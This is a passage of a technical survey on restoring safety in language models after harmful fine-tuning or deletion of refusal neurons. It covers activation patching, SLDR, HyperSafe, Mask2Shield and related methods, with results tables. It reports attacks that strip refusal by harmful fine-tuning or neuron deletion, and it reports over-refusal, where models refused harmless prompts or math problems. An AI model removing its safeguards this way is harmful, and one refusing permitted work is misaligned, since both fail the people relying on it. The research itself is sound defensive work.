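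Another way to repair a model is to replace some of its activations while it runs. In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher tried this on a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned with LoRA to give bad medical advice. The goal was to restore safe advice rather than refusal, but the experiment also tests whether changing the activations of a few components is enough to reverse the effects of harmful fine-tuning.

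The search covered 784 attention heads and 224 MLP slices, for a total of 1,008 components. The researcher tested 200 of them with activation patching, copying one component's values at a time from the original model. A greedy search then combined the most helpful ones, rejecting any that lowered a science score too far. It selected 17 heads in layers 12–19 and no MLP slices.

A language model, which did not know which method had produced each answer, judged the answers to 36 new medical questions.

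| Version or repair | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads copied | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Single direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |

Copying the heads worked much better than removing a single direction (the average difference between the two models' activations). The gap is too large to be explained by chance in which questions were chosen, but the experiment used only one training seed. In a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a repair using 14 components raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model.

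The comparison also favours the heads, because copying them replaces 2,176 numbers for every token. Those numbers come from a full run of the original model, so they include the effects of all its earlier layers. Copying the 17 heads is enough to make the correction, but the damage therefore need not be in their weights. The components that fine-tuning had changed most were not the ones that helped most. The method requires both models to be in memory, and nobody has turned it into a lasting change to the weights.

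How much a single direction can repair seems to depend on the model. Lee and colleagues also tried patching only the main direction of the difference between the two models' residual streams. This achieved at most 39% of the effect of full patching in Llama-3.1-8B, but 89–100% in OLMo-2-13B. In Qwen2.5-14B, adding a refusal direction raised refusals of harmful prompts to 98%, almost the original rate, but the model then refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts.

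### Repairs that switch on only for harmful requests

*SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies its repair only when someone makes a harmful request, so the repair doesn't need to preserve the customer's task. It finds important layers much as SafeLayer does, but strengthens and weakens one layer at a time. It then selects the layer that increases refusal most when strengthened and the one that reduces it most, and trains a LoRA on those two layers with 100 harmful prompts and safe answers.

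At run time, the system compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmful and harmless prompts. It switches the LoRA on only if the prompt is, on average, more similar to the harmful ones. The table compares SLDR with three repairs that are always on. Panacea perturbs the fine-tuned weights, and one-shot fine-tuning retrains the model on very little safety data. The figures are averages for Llama-3.1-8B after training on film reviews mixed with 0–20% harmful data. Llama-Guard-3-8B judged which responses were unsafe.

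| Repair | Unsafe responses | Accuracy on reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 92.4 |
| Antidote | 1.5 | 84.9 |
| Panacea | 5.2 | 89.3 |
| One-shot fine-tuning | 4.1 | 90.6 |
| SLDR | 0.1 | 92.3 |

SLDR keeps its accuracy on the film reviews because its repair is switched off when the model answers them. Film reviews look little like harmful requests, so they are an easy test of whether the repair stays off for harmless inputs. A customer's harmless questions about drugs or weapons would be a harder test.

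*HyperSafe* (2026) does not change the fine-tuned weights at all. It generates a small classifier for each fine-tuned model, and prompts that the classifier flags as harmful receive a refusal. This reduced harmful responses from 19–31% to below 1%, and task accuracy stayed within 1% of the fine-tuned model's on average. Such a system can restore safe behaviour without restoring refusal in the weights, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the classifier.

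### Training a model to refuse without its main safety neurons

People who have the weights can also delete the neurons that refusal depends on. *Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to keep refusing after such a deletion. It selects neurons in the gate and up matrices with the same kind of probe that NeST uses, then switches those neurons off whenever the model trains on a harmful prompt. Training can still change all the weights, whereas SafeNeuron, an earlier method, freezes the safety neurons and trains the rest.

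Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two contributions exceeds 0.5. The selected neurons contribute 0.8 and the other neurons contribute 0.1. Ordinary refusal training changes little, because the sum is already 0.9. If the selected neurons are turned off during training, the sum is only 0.1, so the loss is high and training strengthens the other neurons' contribution, perhaps to 0.8. When the selected neurons are turned back on, either contribution alone is enough for refusal.

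Each training step also includes a harmless prompt, which the model processes with all its neurons on. A frozen copy of the original model acts as a teacher for these prompts. The loss is

loss = 5 × L_refuse + 0.5 × L_keep

L_refuse = − average over tokens of log p_S(y)

L_keep = average over tokens of Σ p₀(v) × log( p₀(v) / p(v) )

Here S is the set of neurons switched off, and p_S(y) is the probability that the masked model gives to the next token y of the refusal. The teacher and the unmasked model give token v the probabilities p₀(v) and p(v), and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Minimising L_refuse trains the model to refuse without the neurons in S, and L_keep penalises any change in its answers to harmless prompts. Training used 600 pairs of prompts and usually took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

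Deleting only the neurons masked in training would be too easy a test, because refusal could have come to depend on another small set. Ying and colleagues therefore selected the neurons to delete separately in each trained model, using a different selection rule. The table shows how many of StrongREJECT's 313 harmful prompts got a harmful response after the deletion, according to Llama-Guard-3-8B and a check for refusal phrases. The SafeNeuron figures come from that method's paper. The last column shows accuracy on GSM8K with no neurons deleted.

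| Model | Original | SafeNeuron | Mask2Shield | GSM8K: original, Mask2Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 183 | 35 | 73.6, 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 56 | 44 | 79.2, 79.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 236 | 20 | 7 | 63.9, 61.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 261 | 54 | 1 | 78.2, 79.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 210 | 23 | 30 | 33.2, 26.5 |
| Phi-4 | 273 | 69 | 1 | 90.2, 88.3 |

The number of harmful responses fell in all ten models, from 80–279 per model to 1–44. Most models kept their mathematical ability, but Gemma lost about a fifth of its maths score.

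The method also worked against a separate published procedure that deletes neurons in five rounds. This procedure succeeded on an average of 96% of AdvBench prompts in four original models and on at most 6% in versions trained with Mask2Shield. However, Gemma-2-9B scored 0.26 on StrongREJECT's own harmfulness scale after Mask2Shield training, even with no neurons deleted, compared with 0.006 for the original. The paper does not explain this increase.

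### What the mask and the teacher contribute

Ying and colleagues retrained three models with parts of the method missing. The first number in each cell is again how many of 313 responses were harmful after deletion. The second is how many of the responses to 100 GSM8K problems contained a refusal phrase.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 220, 1 | 120, 0 | 225, 0 |
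| Random mask of equal size | 209, 0 | 103, 0 | 217, 0 |
| Selected mask, no teacher | 0, 73 | 1, 45 | 4, 27 |
| Full method | 2, 0 | 7, 0 | 4, 0 |

The random-mask control is strong evidence that the choice of neurons to turn off during training matters. A random mask probably leaves refusal intact, so the model has little to learn from training with it. But any mask that stops the model from refusing might work as well as this one.

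Without the teacher, the models were just as robust but often refused to do mathematics. The full method fixed this. However, mathematics problems are as easy a test of over-refusal as the reasoning questions used for NeST, and Ying and colleagues did not use XSTest.

### Keeping refusal from concentrating again

To check whether refusal had moved to another small set of neurons, Ying and colleagues deleted more and more of the highest-scoring neurons from a trained Llama-3.2-1B. They used another classifier, from HarmBench, to count harmful responses and a language model to judge whether the text was still meaningful.

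| Neurons deleted | Harmful responses out of 313 | Meaningful responses out of 313 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 313 |
| 2% | 11 | 313 |
| 5% | 18 | 213 |
| 10% | 16 | 0 |

The model lost the ability to write before it lost much of its safety. This is good evidence that safety had not become concentrated in a new set of weights that the selection rule could find, though it comes only from a very small model.

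*No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) tries to prevent this concentration by adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. If each neuron contributes c to refusal, dropout makes the total vary by an amount that grows with the sum of c². One neuron that contributes 1 gives a sum of 1, while ten that contribute 0.1 each give a sum of 0.1. Training therefore favours many small contributions over a few large ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers deleted the refusal neurons in two rounds, located them again after each round, and found that the model had kept refusing by relying on different ones.

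*NeuronGuard* (2026) also trains refusal with the safety neurons off, but adds a term that keeps the model's whole output distribution similar with and without them. This is meant to stop the model from learning a refusal phrase while its other predictions become unstable.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested its own form of redundancy training with the set-difference method that Wei's group used. In the trained versions of four models, deleting the selected neurons reduced safety much less than in the originals but reduced ordinary accuracy more. The researchers take this as a sign of greater redundancy. Refusal may also have come to share more neurons with other abilities, which would make it harder to remove without ruining the model.

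Fine-tuning may weaken refusal behaviour that survives deletion, but Ying and colleagues did not test this. In the example with two contributions of 0.8, deleting one leaves the other intact, but training on harmful answers can lower both.
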